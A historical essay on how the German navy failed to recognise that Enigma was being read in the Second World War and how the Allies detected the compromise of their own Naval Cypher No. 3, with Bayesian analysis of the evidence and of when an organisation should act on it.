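The radar explanation was hard to dislodge because much of it was true. Allied aircraft began hunting U-boats with radar early in 1941. In the spring of 1942 the Germans captured a 150-centimetre radar set, and that summer they tested the Metox, a simple receiver that detected radar at wavelengths from 60 to 265 centimetres and gave a boat time to dive. In February and March 1943 the Allies introduced a 10-centimetre radar, which the Metox could not detect.

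OP-20-G followed the German search for the cause through decrypted messages. On 7 March the commander of U-156 reported a new kind of radar against which the Metox was useless. He was right, but headquarters took until September to establish it. In the meantime it pursued other ideas:

- **Inaudible signals.** The technicians supposed that the new radar produced tones too high to hear, and added a visual indicator called the "Magic Eye". By chance, Allied naval aircraft in the Mediterranean were using such a signal at the time. The indicator detected them, and for perhaps two months the Germans thought they had solved the problem.
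- **Infrared.** Some crews had seen a dull red glow on attacking aircraft. The navy coated boats with a paint meant to absorb infrared and sent experimental detectors to sea, and it held to this suspicion all summer.
- **Radiation from the Metox.** Tests showed that the receiver itself gave off strong signals. In mid-August headquarters banned it and ordered each commander to remove an essential part, lock it away and record this in the log. The replacement radiated about one twenty-fifth as much, but in November headquarters banned that too.

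The fear that Allied aircraft were homing on radiation from the Metox was reasonable. The Allies had considered this method and gave it up only because it was too difficult to use aboard an aircraft. Losses continued even after the Germans reached the correct answer, centimetre radar. Their first receiver for it, the Naxos, had a very short range and an aerial that the crew had to take down before every dive. The commander of U-625 was lost at sea in January 1944 after trouble with the Naxos during an air attack. Early in 1944 the German navy fitted out two boats, U-406 and U-473, to investigate every type of Allied radar, but the Allies sank both.

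Whenever a countermeasure failed, the staff could suppose that the Allies had another detector or that the receiver needed improvement. The discovery of centimetre radar must have strengthened this habit, because it confirmed their months-long suspicion of a hidden device.

The error was harder to see because two of the U-boats' protections failed within a few months of each other. The fourth rotor had shut out the British codebreakers for most of 1942, and the Metox had worked well in the second half of that year. Ratcliff dates the codebreakers' return to December 1942 and fairly continuous reading to late March 1943, just as the new radar was coming into service. Anyone who looked only at the rising losses could not have told the two causes apart.

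Radar lets an aircraft find a submarine within range, but it does not tell the pilot which part of the ocean to search. At least one German report recognized this limit. A 1944 naval paper on cipher security, apparently the same one that called a solution of Enigma conceivable, noted that enemy airborne radar was often surprisingly efficient and concluded that it must be getting decisive help from direction finding. At the Nuremberg trial, Dönitz still attributed the turn in the Atlantic to aircraft with radar.

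### Explanations supplied by the Allies

Before attacking a U-boat they had found through a decrypt, the Allies often sent an aircraft to sight it, so that the crew would report the aircraft and headquarters would think it had led to the attack. Meyer judges that this hid the source of most attacks fairly well, but that the Allies were careless about U-boat meetings. When the Germans reviewed the meetings, they noticed that Allied forces had turned up at every one between 3 and 11 August 1943, a marked change from the weeks before.

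The cover for Allied codebreaking was better over a longer period. American analysts later tried to review the 48 major U-boat meetings between September 1943 and March 1944 as the German command would have seen them. Crews had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* concludes that such irregular Allied appearances made it difficult to generalize, especially for a staff that already believed Allied patrols were everywhere. The exception was the southern Indian Ocean, where losses did cause alarm. Some of the irregularity may have come from slow decryption or a shortage of aircraft within range rather than deliberate restraint, but the German command would have seen the same pattern either way.

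Some uses of the decrypts left the Germans almost nothing to explain. When the Allies steered a convoy around a line of waiting U-boats, the Germans saw only that the boats had failed to find it. According to Times Higher Education, they attributed this to good British detection equipment.

The Americans also searched German messages for signs of suspicion after each attack that relied directly on decrypts. But many commanders did not trust intelligence that supposedly came from agents, and Meyer writes that the codebreakers had to tell them the real source before they would use it. Each disclosure put the secret at some risk.

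### Remedies for stolen keys

The navy answered each alarm with a new precaution, usually one that would have shut out an enemy with a stolen key sheet. Its officers believed to the end that the danger was stolen cipher material. In September 1944 the Russians tried to salvage U-250 from shallow water. That December headquarters told all boats to store their cipher papers where water could reach the soluble print, to pull out the plugs and mix up the rotors when the machine was not in use, and to let only three officers know the keyword orders. In January 1945 it warned that the enemy was trying in every possible way to board U-boats for their cipher material.

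These were reasonable precautions against a real danger, but they also allowed an inquiry to end without deciding whether the cipher itself was sound. After losing the second of its two tankers in March 1944, the navy issued its special settings and new editions of some cipher publications, and the alarm died down. Headquarters does not seem to have asked what it should expect to see at its next rendezvous if the new settings had failed.

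German security measures could help even when the Germans had misjudged the threat. In November 1942, when the British captured army Enigma keys in North Africa, the Germans stopped sending certain routine messages. The British had been using those messages as guesses at the text of encrypted messages, and Meyer says the change set them back for some time. He thinks that, in general, the "somewhat blind" German measures against capture and betrayal made Allied codebreaking much harder. But the Germans could not tell which measures had worked, or why, so they had no reason to extend the good ones.

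### The price of a new machine

The Germans had built more than 30,000 standard Enigmas by the end of the war, all with the same rotor wiring. Each machine had five rotors, so changing the wiring would have required at least 150,000 new rotors, a number the Army Security Agency considered prohibitive. The army had also designed its signals vehicles around the existing case, which left little room for extra parts, and every network had to stay compatible with the others.

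There were easier ways to improve the machine, such as a reflector that the user could rewire. The bombes depended on knowing the reflector's wiring, and the Americans had to build new machines to attack the rewirable version. The Army Security Agency believed that if all the German services had adopted it, Allied solutions would have become rare and then stopped, because the codebreakers needed today's messages to guess the contents of tomorrow's. The German navy planned to introduce the reflector in 1942 but never did. The army at first called it too much trouble. The air force used it for especially important messages and then put the ordinary reflector back for routine ones. According to Meyer, the Allies solved it because of such misuse.

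Officials also put off a decision on the settable rotor, the *Lückenfüllerwalze*. Meyer says they did so because they still considered Enigma secure, whereas the army's war diary mentions only the wait for test results. Both explanations may be true. If officials had believed the enemy was reading their messages every day, they probably would have hurried the tests or not waited for them.

A complete replacement, Cipher Device 39, was supposed to appear in 1939. In May 1944 the developers were demonstrating a model, but the factory in Frankfurt was in ruins. They hoped to start large-scale production elsewhere by the end of the year. All these projects were hard to justify when they competed for money and labour, because their costs were certain but they would help only if Enigma was insecure, which one inquiry after another had denied.

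### Blind or suspicious?

Historians disagree about how much the Germans knew. Ratcliff describes a failure of the whole intelligence system, in which Nazism played only a minor part and rigid procedures, complacency and an unwillingness to admit mistakes mattered more. She also argues that German leaders gave intelligence low priority, so the agencies competed for scarce resources instead of sharing results. She contrasts this with Allied practice, perhaps too sharply. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Dermot Turing's *The Enigma Traitors* notes that Turing gives many examples of both sides neglecting the security of their own communications.

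Meyer thinks the Germans suspected a great deal. He writes that from 1943 they acted as if they knew a large, mechanized Allied effort was attacking Enigma. They removed the letter groups that showed which key a message used, split their traffic among more keys and moved what they could to cable. In northern Italy in 1943, the air force's intercept staff had orders to send secret reports by enciphered teleprinter and to use Enigma only in exceptional cases. A sergeant on that staff recalled that they replaced the numbers of Allied units with code words in their reports in case the enemy was deciphering Enigma.

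The sergeant's statement is good evidence because it gives the reason for the precaution. Most of the other measures are weaker evidence, since any army that knows its enemy listens to its radio will prefer cable and will want to hide which network a message belongs to, even if it trusts its cipher.

Meyer compares Enigma with Tunny, the British name for an enciphered teleprinter that the German army trusted completely. In May 1943 about twenty people in Britain read 1.4 million letters of Tunny traffic. Since the Germans tightened Enigma but never doubted Tunny, Meyer suspects a partial leak, perhaps gossip from someone who knew that the British had broken Enigma but not that they had broken Tunny. A simpler possible explanation is that the Germans had lost many Enigmas to the enemy and had seen Polish decrypts, whereas the Allies did not capture a Tunny machine until the war in Europe was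 over. Meyer himself observes that German confidence in a machine depended more on news of its capture or solution than on skilled analysis. For example, when the British captured another type of enciphered teleprinter in North Africa, the Germans soon banned secret messages on it, although it was much harder to break than Tunny.

His warning against relying on postwar interrogations is better supported. In 1946 the Army Security Agency wrote that agents had not given Germany even a hint of the Allied success. It relied heavily on testimony from the high command's cryptanalysts, who had not seen the report of August 1943. They could have answered honestly and still misled their questioners about what Germany as a whole had heard.

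The army's war diary supports both historians. In March 1944 the army's analysts found that a treacherous cipher clerk could give away the daily key by choosing just five message settings according to a prearranged rule, and that German monitors would notice nothing even if they checked carefully. In April the office sent Buggisch to discuss a remedy. In May it found that four overlapping messages of about 250 letters each would be enough to reconstruct an army daily key, given many auxiliary machines. Meyer takes the interest in machinery and betrayal as a sign that the army had more than a slight suspicion of the Allied attack. He also says the Germans strongly suspected particular clerks of giving away keys this way, but the entries show only that they studied the possibility.

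Other entries in the same diary fit Ratcliff's account better. In November 1941 an Enigma study fell behind because the mathematician responsible, a private named Luzius, had to spend much of his time guarding a British prisoner. In August 1942 more urgent tasks interrupted the work. By May 1943 no one in the office knew everything it had already discovered about Enigma, and the old reports were so confusing that a summary would take months. A year later the analysts finished the summary for the machine without a plugboard, and only then began one for the machine the army was using.

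*Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* argues that the army's codebreakers always worried that the enemy might solve Enigma, while the navy's security analysts lacked imagination and kept blaming captured papers. The inquiries support this until 1944, when Frowein convinced the navy that Enigma could be solved in theory. But the navy did more to protect its Enigma traffic. It gave its U-boats a fourth rotor and later individual ciphers, and it was the only service to act on Frowein's results, while the more suspicious army long resisted the new reflector. The army's analysts could raise doubts, but other offices decided what equipment the troops received.

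The two historians are closer on the central point than they first appear. Meyer accepts that the Germans never made the simple changes that would have made Enigma unreadable, and he infers that they never discovered it was being read. They may have thought traitors were handing over the daily keys, which would explain why they took so many precautions with Enigma but kept using it.

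## How strong was the evidence, and when should an organization act on it?

Crews reported Allied forces at 21 of the 48 major U-boat meetings, held from September 1943 to March 1944, that OP-20-G reviewed. The other 27 passed without a reported disturbance.

That count means little without an estimate of how many meetings ordinary patrols would have disturbed without codebreaking. Suppose the German staff had expected patrols alone to disturb 40 per cent of the meetings, and patrols helped by codebreaking to disturb 50 per cent. The actual figure of 44 per cent would have favoured neither explanation. If they had expected patrols alone to disturb only 20 per cent, and still expected 50 per cent with codebreaking, the same result would have been about 700 times as probable with codebreaking as without it. The German staff thought Allied patrols were everywhere, so they could learn little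 from the total.

For much of the Atlantic this belief was reasonable. One day's entry in *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, the U-boat command's record, lists nine sightings of U-boats at the beginning of September 1943, eight in the Atlantic and one somewhere near the Cape. The same entry lists a meeting between five boats and the tanker *Brake* in the Indian Ocean on 8 September. *Brake* survived and was still supplying boats the following March. Patrols were a much poorer explanation for the loss of two tankers in such empty waters.

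Convoys that evaded the U-boats were even weaker evidence. In the first two weeks of January 1943, soon after the Allies had begun reading U-boat messages again, the boats made only one contact with a North Atlantic convoy. Dönitz noted on 15 January that they had missed four since the end of December. He concluded, correctly, that the enemy had at last left the routes it had used for nearly six months. He had never understood why it had kept to them so long. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence*, a postwar study for the US Navy, calculated how much ocean a U-boat effectively searched per day when German codebreakers had not revealed the convoy's route. The figure fell from 2,450 square miles in late 1942 to 1,400 in the first five months of 1943. But monthly figures ranged from zero to more than 5,000, so the Germans could easily have attributed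 the drop to bad luck or bad weather.

### Weighing a disturbed meeting

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule shows how far the evidence should change someone's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

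The numbers in this example are assumed, not estimates for the real war. A naval staff knows that enemy radar is good and puts the probability that the enemy is reading its cipher at 5 per cent. In a heavily patrolled area, radar and other ordinary means bring the enemy to 60 per cent of meetings. Codebreaking, if the enemy has it, would by itself bring the enemy to 60 per cent of meetings in any ocean. If the two work independently, the enemy misses a meeting only when both fail, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time. The probability that a meeting is disturbed is therefore 0.84 if the enemy is reading the cipher and 0.60 if not, a likelihood ratio of 1.4.

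In a remote ocean, the enemy finds only 10 per cent of meetings by ordinary means. With codebreaking as well, it misses 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 per cent and finds 64 per cent, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 0.64 / 0.10 = 6.4. The table gives the probability that the enemy is reading the cipher after a run of independent disturbed meetings.

| Disturbed meetings | Patrolled area (ratio 1.4) | Remote ocean (ratio 6.4) |
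|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 6.9% | 25% |
| Two | 9.4% | 68% |
| Three | 13% | 93% |
| Ten | 60% | Almost 100% |

The starting estimate matters less than one might expect. A staff that started with an estimate of 1 per cent would still reach 6 per cent after one disturbed meeting in the remote ocean and 29 per cent after two.

A ratio as low as 1.4 is plausible for patrolled waters. The Operations Evaluation Group studied a stretch of the central Atlantic from June to mid-September 1943, where American escort carriers were hunting U-boats. It counted a boat as exposed for up to five days once the Allies had decrypted a message giving its position:

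| | Exposed boats | Other boats |
|---|---|---|
| Days at sea in the area | 246 | 1,673 |
| Attacks | 9 (3.7% a day) | 35 (2.1% a day) |
| Sinkings | 5 (2.0% a day) | 10 (0.6% a day) |

Exposure raised the daily risk of attack by a factor of about 1.75 and the risk of sinking by about 3.4, though the second figure rests on only five lost boats. Neither is quite the ratio the Germans needed, because codebreaking had also helped the Allies find the other boats. The Allies had learned from months of decrypts how German refuelling worked, so they could take a burst of radio signals from a small area as a sign of a meeting, even when they couldn't read the signals. In July the carriers made four of their nine main attacks that way, without a useful decrypt, so a German officer who blamed direction finding for those four would have been largely right.

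### Adding up weak evidence

An investigator who treats each disturbed meeting in the patrolled area as a new case starts from a 5 per cent probability that the enemy is reading the cipher, raises it to 6.9 per cent and closes the file. After ten such inquiries, each reasonable on its own, he still thinks the cipher is almost certainly safe, although the ten meetings together make it more likely than not that the enemy is reading it. He would have seen this if he had started each inquiry from the result of the last one.

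The German navy's inquiries seem to have worked much like this. In March 1943 the staff set aside two or three Allied position reports that it could not explain. In August it judged the warning from Washington improbable, and in 1944 it examined the tanker losses in isolation. Suppose such a warning was ten times as likely to arrive if it was true as if it was false. It would then have raised the probability of a compromise from 5 per cent to 34 per cent, and two disturbed meetings in a remote ocean would have raised it to 96 per cent. Without the warning, the two meetings would have raised it to only 68 per cent.

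The calculation should also include undisturbed meetings. With the assumed numbers, each one multiplies the odds by 0.4 in either ocean, so the 60 per cent in the table holds only if there were no meetings besides the ten disturbed ones. Adding one undisturbed meeting would lower it to 38 per cent. In the remote ocean, three disturbed meetings and two undisturbed ones still give 69 per cent. The Germans did have undisturbed meetings in the far south. One was *Brake*'s in September, and at another U-178 refuelled from the *Charlotte Schliemann* before that tanker was lost.

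If an enemy deliberately leaves some meetings alone, undisturbed meetings are weaker evidence that the cipher is secure, and there are fewer disturbed meetings to suggest that it has been broken.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the events are independent, meaning that under either explanation one disturbance does not make the next more likely. At sea they often were not independent, because a carrier group that had found one boat was well placed to find its neighbours. Of the 44 attacks in the Operations Evaluation Group's study, 37 fell within nine short campaigns, most of them around refuelling meetings. If ten disturbed meetings all fell within three such campaigns, they would be little stronger as evidence than three independent ones, and the probability would be nearer 13 per cent than 60. The unbroken run of disturbed meetings in early August 1943 is weaker evidence than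 it looks, because it included repeated attempts by the same few boats, which aircraft had already found. The staff would have had to group the incidents by the patrol that might have caused them before multiplying the ratios.

### What the discovery of radar should have changed

Psychologists and statisticians use "explaining away" for a correct form of reasoning. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard case, in which several independent causes can produce the same effect. Seeing the effect makes each cause more probable. Learning that one cause is present then makes the others less probable, because they are less needed to explain the effect.

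Suppose the staff in the example thinks there is an even chance that enemy radar is good. Without good radar, the enemy would disturb only 10 per cent of meetings by ordinary means, even in the patrolled area. One disturbed meeting now raises the probability that the enemy is reading the cipher from 5 to 10 per cent. If the staff then captures an excellent radar set, the probability should fall, but only to 6.9 per cent, which is still higher than before the meeting. It would return to 5 per cent only if radar made a disturbance just as likely without codebreaking as with it, for example by finding every boat every time.

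The German navy was right to worry less about its cipher once it knew that Allied aircraft had centimetre radar, but the radar did not prove that the cipher was secure. Thinking that it did is a common error. Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado (2018) found in three experiments, reported in *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, that people wrongly assume evidence supports neither of two competing explanations if both predict it equally well. That assumption is correct only when exactly one of the explanations must be true. An aircraft over a meeting point was evidence both that the Allies had good radar and that they had broken the cipher, and in 1943 both were true.

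The ratio of 6.4 compares an enemy that reads the messages with one that does not, but a stolen key sheet or a mole at headquarters would also make a disturbed meeting more likely. The loss of two tankers was therefore strong evidence of some compromise, but much weaker evidence of a system break in particular.

### How sure is sure enough?

An organization does not have to believe that its cipher is broken before replacing it. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy is reading the cipher, *C* the cost of replacing it and *L* the loss that replacement would prevent if the enemy is. Replacement saves *p* × *L* on average and costs *C* whatever the truth is, so it is worthwhile when

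*p* > *C* / *L*

If the loss is twenty times the cost, a probability of 5 per cent is enough to justify acting. The staff in the example started at exactly 5 per cent, so a single disturbed meeting, even in patrolled waters, would have raised their estimate above the threshold. General Martini's confidence in Enigma had fallen to 80 per cent, so he should have wanted a new machine if the loss was more than five times the cost.

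If the staff instead insists on being 95 per cent sure, it has to wait for 18 independent disturbed meetings in the patrolled area, or four in the remote ocean, and it loses ships in the meantime. Such a high threshold makes sense only when replacing the cipher does nearly as much harm as continuing to use a broken one. It is more appropriate for accusing a person of treason, because a false accusation ruins someone innocent, while replacing a sound machine wastes money and labour. Even so, Meyer observes that it generally takes a shock to make an organization change to a completely new cipher system.

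The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *L*, which is easy to overstate. A new machine cannot prevent losses before it arrives, and the enemy may break it too, as the British broke the four-rotor Enigma after about ten months. The loss is also hard to measure. According to the Operations Evaluation Group, refuelling could double a U-boat's time on patrol, from 16–20 days to as many as 36, and by June 1944 the Allies had sunk 16 of the 18 submarines built or adapted for refuelling. They caught ten of these on station, and in five cases a decrypt could have led them directly to the boat. But even with records from both sides, the group could not determine how much of the wider U-boat defeat was due to codebreaking.

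A rough range is often enough for a decision. If the loss from a compromise would be between ten and fifty times the cost of acting, the threshold for action is a probability of compromise between 2 and 10 per cent. A staff that already puts the probability at 25 per cent does not need a better estimate. Cheaper measures have lower thresholds, so a doubt too small to justify replacing every Enigma machine might still have justified introducing the rewirable reflector.

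### A meeting announced only by cipher

When the probability is close to the threshold, or when the staff cannot tell a system break from stolen keys, a test that distinguishes between the possible explanations may be more useful than another review of old incidents. The German navy almost ran such a test by accident in March 1944. American analysts thought that headquarters feared captured keys, talkative prisoners or leaks by enlisted men. The special setting "Maske" should have guarded against all three, since only the commanders of four submarines could read the message with the new meeting place. When the Allies then sank two boats in the area, headquarters had a reason to doubt that it had found the leak. The test was not clean, though, because an enemy that had read the earlier message with the original meeting place might already have been nearby, or the boats might have given themselves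 away by radio.

A deliberate test could have avoided these problems. As after Tarrafal, headquarters could have announced a false meeting by cipher, this time in an empty part of the ocean, and had an observer watch the spot. Headquarters would have had to tell the boats named in the order, before they sailed, to ignore it. It would also have had to brief the observer ashore, because any radio message to or from the observer would have spoiled the test. The observer would have had to watch for aircraft as well as warships.

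The test could do much more to expose a broken cipher than to clear a sound one. Suppose an enemy reading the cipher would come to such a meeting half the time, and that otherwise a ship or aircraft would turn up by chance in 2 per cent of cases. A visit would then have a likelihood ratio of 25 and would raise the probability that the cipher was broken from 5 per cent to 57 per cent. If nobody came, the probability would fall only to 2.6 per cent. With a more cautious enemy that came one time in five, a visit would still raise the probability to 34 per cent, but the absence of a visit would lower it only to 4.1 per cent.

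If the Germans had tested Enigma in 1943 by ordering a false U-boat meeting, the absence of Allied forces could easily have misled them. That spring, the Allies learned of several refuelling meetings promptly from decrypts but did not act on them, either because they had no forces available or because they wanted to protect the source. In mid-July, Allied codebreakers were at least two weeks behind with almost all U-boat messages. A false order sent then with a few days' notice would have drawn no Allied forces, and headquarters might have taken this as proof that Enigma was safe. Repeating the test in different months would have helped against decryption delays, but not much against an enemy with a fixed policy of not acting on such decrypts, because that policy would have kept its forces away every time.

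The navy could also have run the test without waiting for a ship to appear. In the winter of 1942–43, while its codebreakers were reading the Allied position estimates, headquarters could have ordered an imaginary boat to wait in an unlikely spot and checked whether the estimates included it. Nobody could have sighted that boat or taken a bearing on it, so its appearance would have meant that someone had read or leaked the order. (Security staff now call a planted false secret of this kind a canary.) To avoid detection, the Allies would have had to keep decrypted positions out of their own reports as well as hold back from acting on them at sea. The opportunity ended in June 1943, when the Allies changed their convoy code and left the German codebreakers able to read very little of it.

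## Did the Allies recognize the compromise of their own codes any sooner?

Unlike the Germans with Enigma, the Allies recognized their worst naval compromise during the war, but they were slow to end it. The British, American and Canadian navies shared Naval Cypher No. 3 for convoy messages in the Atlantic, and the B-Dienst was reading much of it by February 1942. Joseph (2002) reports in *Revealed*, an article for The Independent, that the codebreakers at Bletchley Park had discovered this by August 1942. The three navies kept using the cipher until June 1943.

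### A codebook and a table of numbers

Naval Cypher No. 3 used books instead of a machine. A clerk replaced each word with a four-figure group from a codebook, then disguised these groups with a printed table of 15,000 others. He chose a starting point in the table and subtracted each code group from the next table group, digit by digit and without carrying. He included an indicator in the message so that the receiving clerk would know where in the table to start.

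The system was weak whenever two messages used the same stretch of the table, which codebreakers call a depth. *British cryptologic security failures in WWII* (2014) gives some sample groups that can show why. Suppose "enemy" is 2591 and "division" is 5538, and two clerks both happen to use the table group 5668:

- The first clerk sends 5668 − 2591 = 3177.
- The second sends 5668 − 5538 = 0130.
- An eavesdropper subtracts one from the other and gets 3177 − 0130 = 3047, which is also 5538 − 2591.

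The table group cancels out, so an analyst who has already rebuilt the codebook only has to look for two likely words whose groups differ by 3047. In August 1942, clerks enciphered 218,000 message groups with the worldwide table, "M". If one edition lasted the whole month, they used each position in it 14 or 15 times on average. The Germans could usually read part of the text with three overlapping messages.

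The British knew that the tables were overloaded. The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945) says that rising traffic called for drastic steps by the beginning of 1942. The Admiralty gave the North Atlantic its own table, "S", that April. It replaced the worldwide table every fifteen days from September and every ten days from February 1943. But these measures changed only the key, not the codebook, and at times in 1942 the Germans read as much as 80 per cent of the messages they intercepted.

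One precaution that did hurt the Germans was disguising the indicators, which the Allies began on 15 December 1942. The Germans could no longer see at a glance which messages overlapped, and they needed until February to recover. The British had tried this in their own ciphers in January 1941. It stopped the Germans from reading them for about four weeks, and after that the Germans read only about a tenth as much as before. The British dropped it that September. Like the German navy, the Admiralty could not tell at the time which of its precautions were working.

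### From suspicion to proof

In Washington, the Atlantic Section of OP-20-G, which studied the U-boats' messages, had the job of finding the leak. OP-20-G's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* follows its investigation from convoy to convoy. On 17 and 18 February 1943, shore commands sent the westbound convoy ON 166 three changes of route, all in Cypher No. 3. On the evening of 18 February, U-boat headquarters was expecting an eastbound convoy, but between 23.22 and 23.49 it suddenly turned two groups of boats against ON 166 and formed a third to cut off any escape to the south. The third group found the convoy on the morning of 20 February, and ON 166 lost 15 ships. On 26 February the section sent a memorandum about the orders to the U-boats to the headquarters of the US fleet, and its commander personally passed on the fear of a compromise.

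The orders were suspicious, but the convoy had also reported its own position by radio several times. Stronger evidence came on 13 March, when the Allies ordered convoy HX 229, then heading northeast, to turn due east off Newfoundland. At 12.14 the next day, U-boat headquarters was still arranging a patrol line for a northeastbound convoy. At 18.47 it sent the boats east at high speed, and half an hour later it told them to find an eastbound convoy. The Atlantic Section checked what the boats had reported to headquarters in between. Five had transmitted, two to give their positions and three to report aircraft, and none had seen a convoy.

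This reasoning was good, and German records later confirmed it. According to the Admiralty review, by the day of the first attacks the Germans had read 16 signals about HX 229 and a neighbouring convoy, SC 122, including the orders to change course. The two convoys lost 22 ships.

Proof that Cypher No. 3 was compromised came in May, from convoy HX 237. On 8 May the section's wall chart showed the convoy safely clear of the nearest U-boats. The next afternoon, radio bearings placed U-boats in its path. A few days later the section deciphered three officer-only messages by guessing that they contained the German for "an expected convoy". The first gave a position as a square on the German naval grid, so the Americans looked for an Allied message that matched the middle of the square. They found one from a convoy escort, sent in Cypher No. 3.

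| | Allied message | German order |
|---|---|---|
| Time of position | 21.30 GMT, 6 May | 23.30 German time (21.30 GMT), 6 May |
| Position | 43°56′N, 48°27′W | 43°57′N, 48°25′W |
| Course | 131° (southeast) | Not known exactly, apparently eastward |
| Speed | 9.5 knots | 9.3 knots |

The two positions are less than two nautical miles apart, and headquarters sent its order about a day after the escort's report. German shore stations taking bearings on the escort's transmission from across the Atlantic would hardly have fixed its position so closely, and a single fix would not have given a speed. The vague course also fits codebreaking, because codebreakers often recover only part of a message. The Germans did not learn that the convoy had turned south until the evening of 8 May, when they cancelled a sweep to the northeast and sent the boats southeast at top speed.

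Later that month the Germans came even closer to quoting an Allied message. On 29 May the US fleet's headquarters announced that the submarine *Herring* was patrolling within 20 miles of 54°N, 42°W. Two days later U-boat headquarters warned its boats of an American submarine within 20 miles of 53°57′N, 41°55′W. A lookout who sighted the submarine would not have known the limits of its patrol area.

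The German navy had rules against this kind of mistake. Orders based on decrypted messages had to be paraphrased and could not mention the source. OP-20-G thought that if the Germans had followed these rules more carefully, the Atlantic Section might never have proved its case.

### Why the change took so long

The Atlantic Section could have had its proof in March. On 22 March it read a German message about convoy TO 2, which was bound for Trinidad, and reported that it described the convoy's course accurately. But the section could not compare it with the Allied messages until May, when it gained access to the US Navy's convoy files. There it found a message of 10 March that listed three points on the route. Each was within eleven miles of a point in the German message, and both messages gave a speed of 13 knots.

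*Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a chapter of the US Navy's wartime history, blames much of the delay on this lack of access. The section had to fight even for daily estimates of convoy positions. The American files were also incomplete, and one German order in February drew on a situation report from Gibraltar that they did not contain. The two navies' communications were so tangled that nobody seemed to know how often a message might be repeated, by whom or in which cipher. The only compromises that the section could identify with certainty were in the officer-only messages, which were the hardest to decipher. The history concludes that closer cooperation between the navies might have settled the question before May.

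British records held some of the missing evidence. HyperWar Foundation's *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942* reproduces a Bletchley Park list with six cases involving Cypher No. 3, the earliest from July 1942. The list dates from June 1943 and draws partly on captured documents, so it does not show when the British recognized each case. But if Bletchley Park knew of the compromise in August 1942, the Atlantic Section spent the following winter looking for a compromise the British had already found. The British also seem to have assigned few people to the problem. Joseph writes that the Admiralty's cipher security staff depended on two experts at Bletchley Park, one of whom headed the whole organization and had little time for the work.

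The American history also describes a natural reluctance to pay for complicated changes without firm proof. Requiring firm proof was too strict when the possible loss was so much larger than the cost. The historian Ralph Erskine told Joseph that changing the cipher was only a printing job and cost next to nothing compared with a ship. He also blamed logistics, poor organization and divided responsibility. The logistics were a real obstacle. The Admiralty had given up one of its own spare codebooks to make Cypher No. 3, so it had to keep its other books in service longer than planned. By April 1943 it assumed that the Germans had recovered many groups from No. 3, but it had no further edition to set aside for the three navies.

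The two navies' accounts differ on what prompted the change. In the American version, the proof from HX 237 persuaded the US fleet's headquarters, and the British had meanwhile reached the same conclusion. The British proposed changing the tables weekly until a new codebook was ready, but signs of compromise multiplied, and Cypher No. 5 replaced No. 3 on 10 June. According to its own review, the Admiralty had already planned to bring in No. 5 for British ships on 1 June, and the navies later agreed to use it for convoys too. The British signals about interim measures date from 7 June, and nobody could have printed a new codebook and delivered it to ships across the Atlantic in three days, so the replacement was clearly well advanced by then, though the proof may have hastened it.

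### Doubts about Cypher No. 5

U-boats returned to the convoy routes in September 1943, and the Atlantic Section soon suspected another compromise. On 16 September U-boat headquarters told a group of boats to expect two westbound convoys on 21 and 23 September. On the morning of 19 September it told them that one could arrive that day, and they attacked convoy ON 202 that night. The convoy's escort had sent three reports in Cypher No. 5 in the meantime. The British replied to the Americans that the Germans could have got a general picture of the convoys from low-grade sources.

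The British had good reasons to consider explanations other than a broken code. Most convoys of one of the two series had used the same route since July, and the U-boats' patrol line lay across it. Two of the boats carried radio teams to listen for convoys. NSA's *Wartime Achievement on Major British Systems* calls the emphasis on low-level codes one of the most striking facts about the German naval codebreakers. OP-20-G later studied the convoys' radio habits and found that shore stations and escorts sent many reports at fixed times before and after each sailing. On the route to the Mediterranean, an enemy could have tracked the convoy schedule from these patterns without reading any messages.

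In October the Allies diverted convoy HX 261 well south of both its standard routes, so the Germans could no longer have predicted its position from those routes alone. On 18 October its escort sent a message in Cypher No. 5 that gave 51°36′N, 30°50′W as the meeting point for stragglers at noon on the 20th. The next evening U-boat headquarters told its boats that an eastbound convoy would be in a certain grid square at noon on the 20th. The square covered 51°00′ to 51°54′N and 29°30′ to 31°00′W, which included the meeting point. The British now agreed that the Germans had read No. 5. The section found a second case in November, involving convoy SC 146, and none after that.

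But the Allies may have blamed the wrong cipher. The Admiralty review, which drew on German records and interrogations, says the Germans had no success with Naval Cypher after No. 5 replaced No. 3. It also says they read the merchant ships' code until the end of the war, apart from an improved convoy version introduced in September 1944. The escort of HX 261 had asked headquarters in Liverpool to broadcast the meeting points to merchant ships. If headquarters did so in the merchant code, the Germans could have read them. In the November case, the Germans seem to have known only the stragglers' route, which the Allies had also sent to merchant ships. The Atlantic Section knew about this second broadcast but suspected the naval message because of its experience with No. 3.

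The match therefore showed that the Germans had read some Allied message, but not which one. The March and May cases were similarly ambiguous because messages were so often repeated in different systems. The safest remedy was to correct both the signalling habits and the cipher, and OP-20-G recommended fewer routine reports and wider use of cipher machines. From November 1943, a machine shared by the two navies took over part of the North Atlantic traffic.

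### The Admiralty's review

Commander Tighe of the Admiralty's Signal Division finished the British review in November 1945. Joseph reports that its contents were so disturbing that the Admiralty made only three copies. Tighe was particularly troubled that from February 1942 until June 1943 the Germans could read almost every daily signal of estimated U-boat positions, often by midnight the same day. They could use these signals to predict how convoys would try to avoid the boats.

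Tighe found that the Germans owed most of their success to cryptanalysis, and only a small part to captured books. British and American experts had overestimated the security of the tables in 1941, much as German experts had overestimated Enigma's. His main lesson was that cipher makers and codebreakers have to work together, and that a navy should systematically attack its own ciphers in peacetime.

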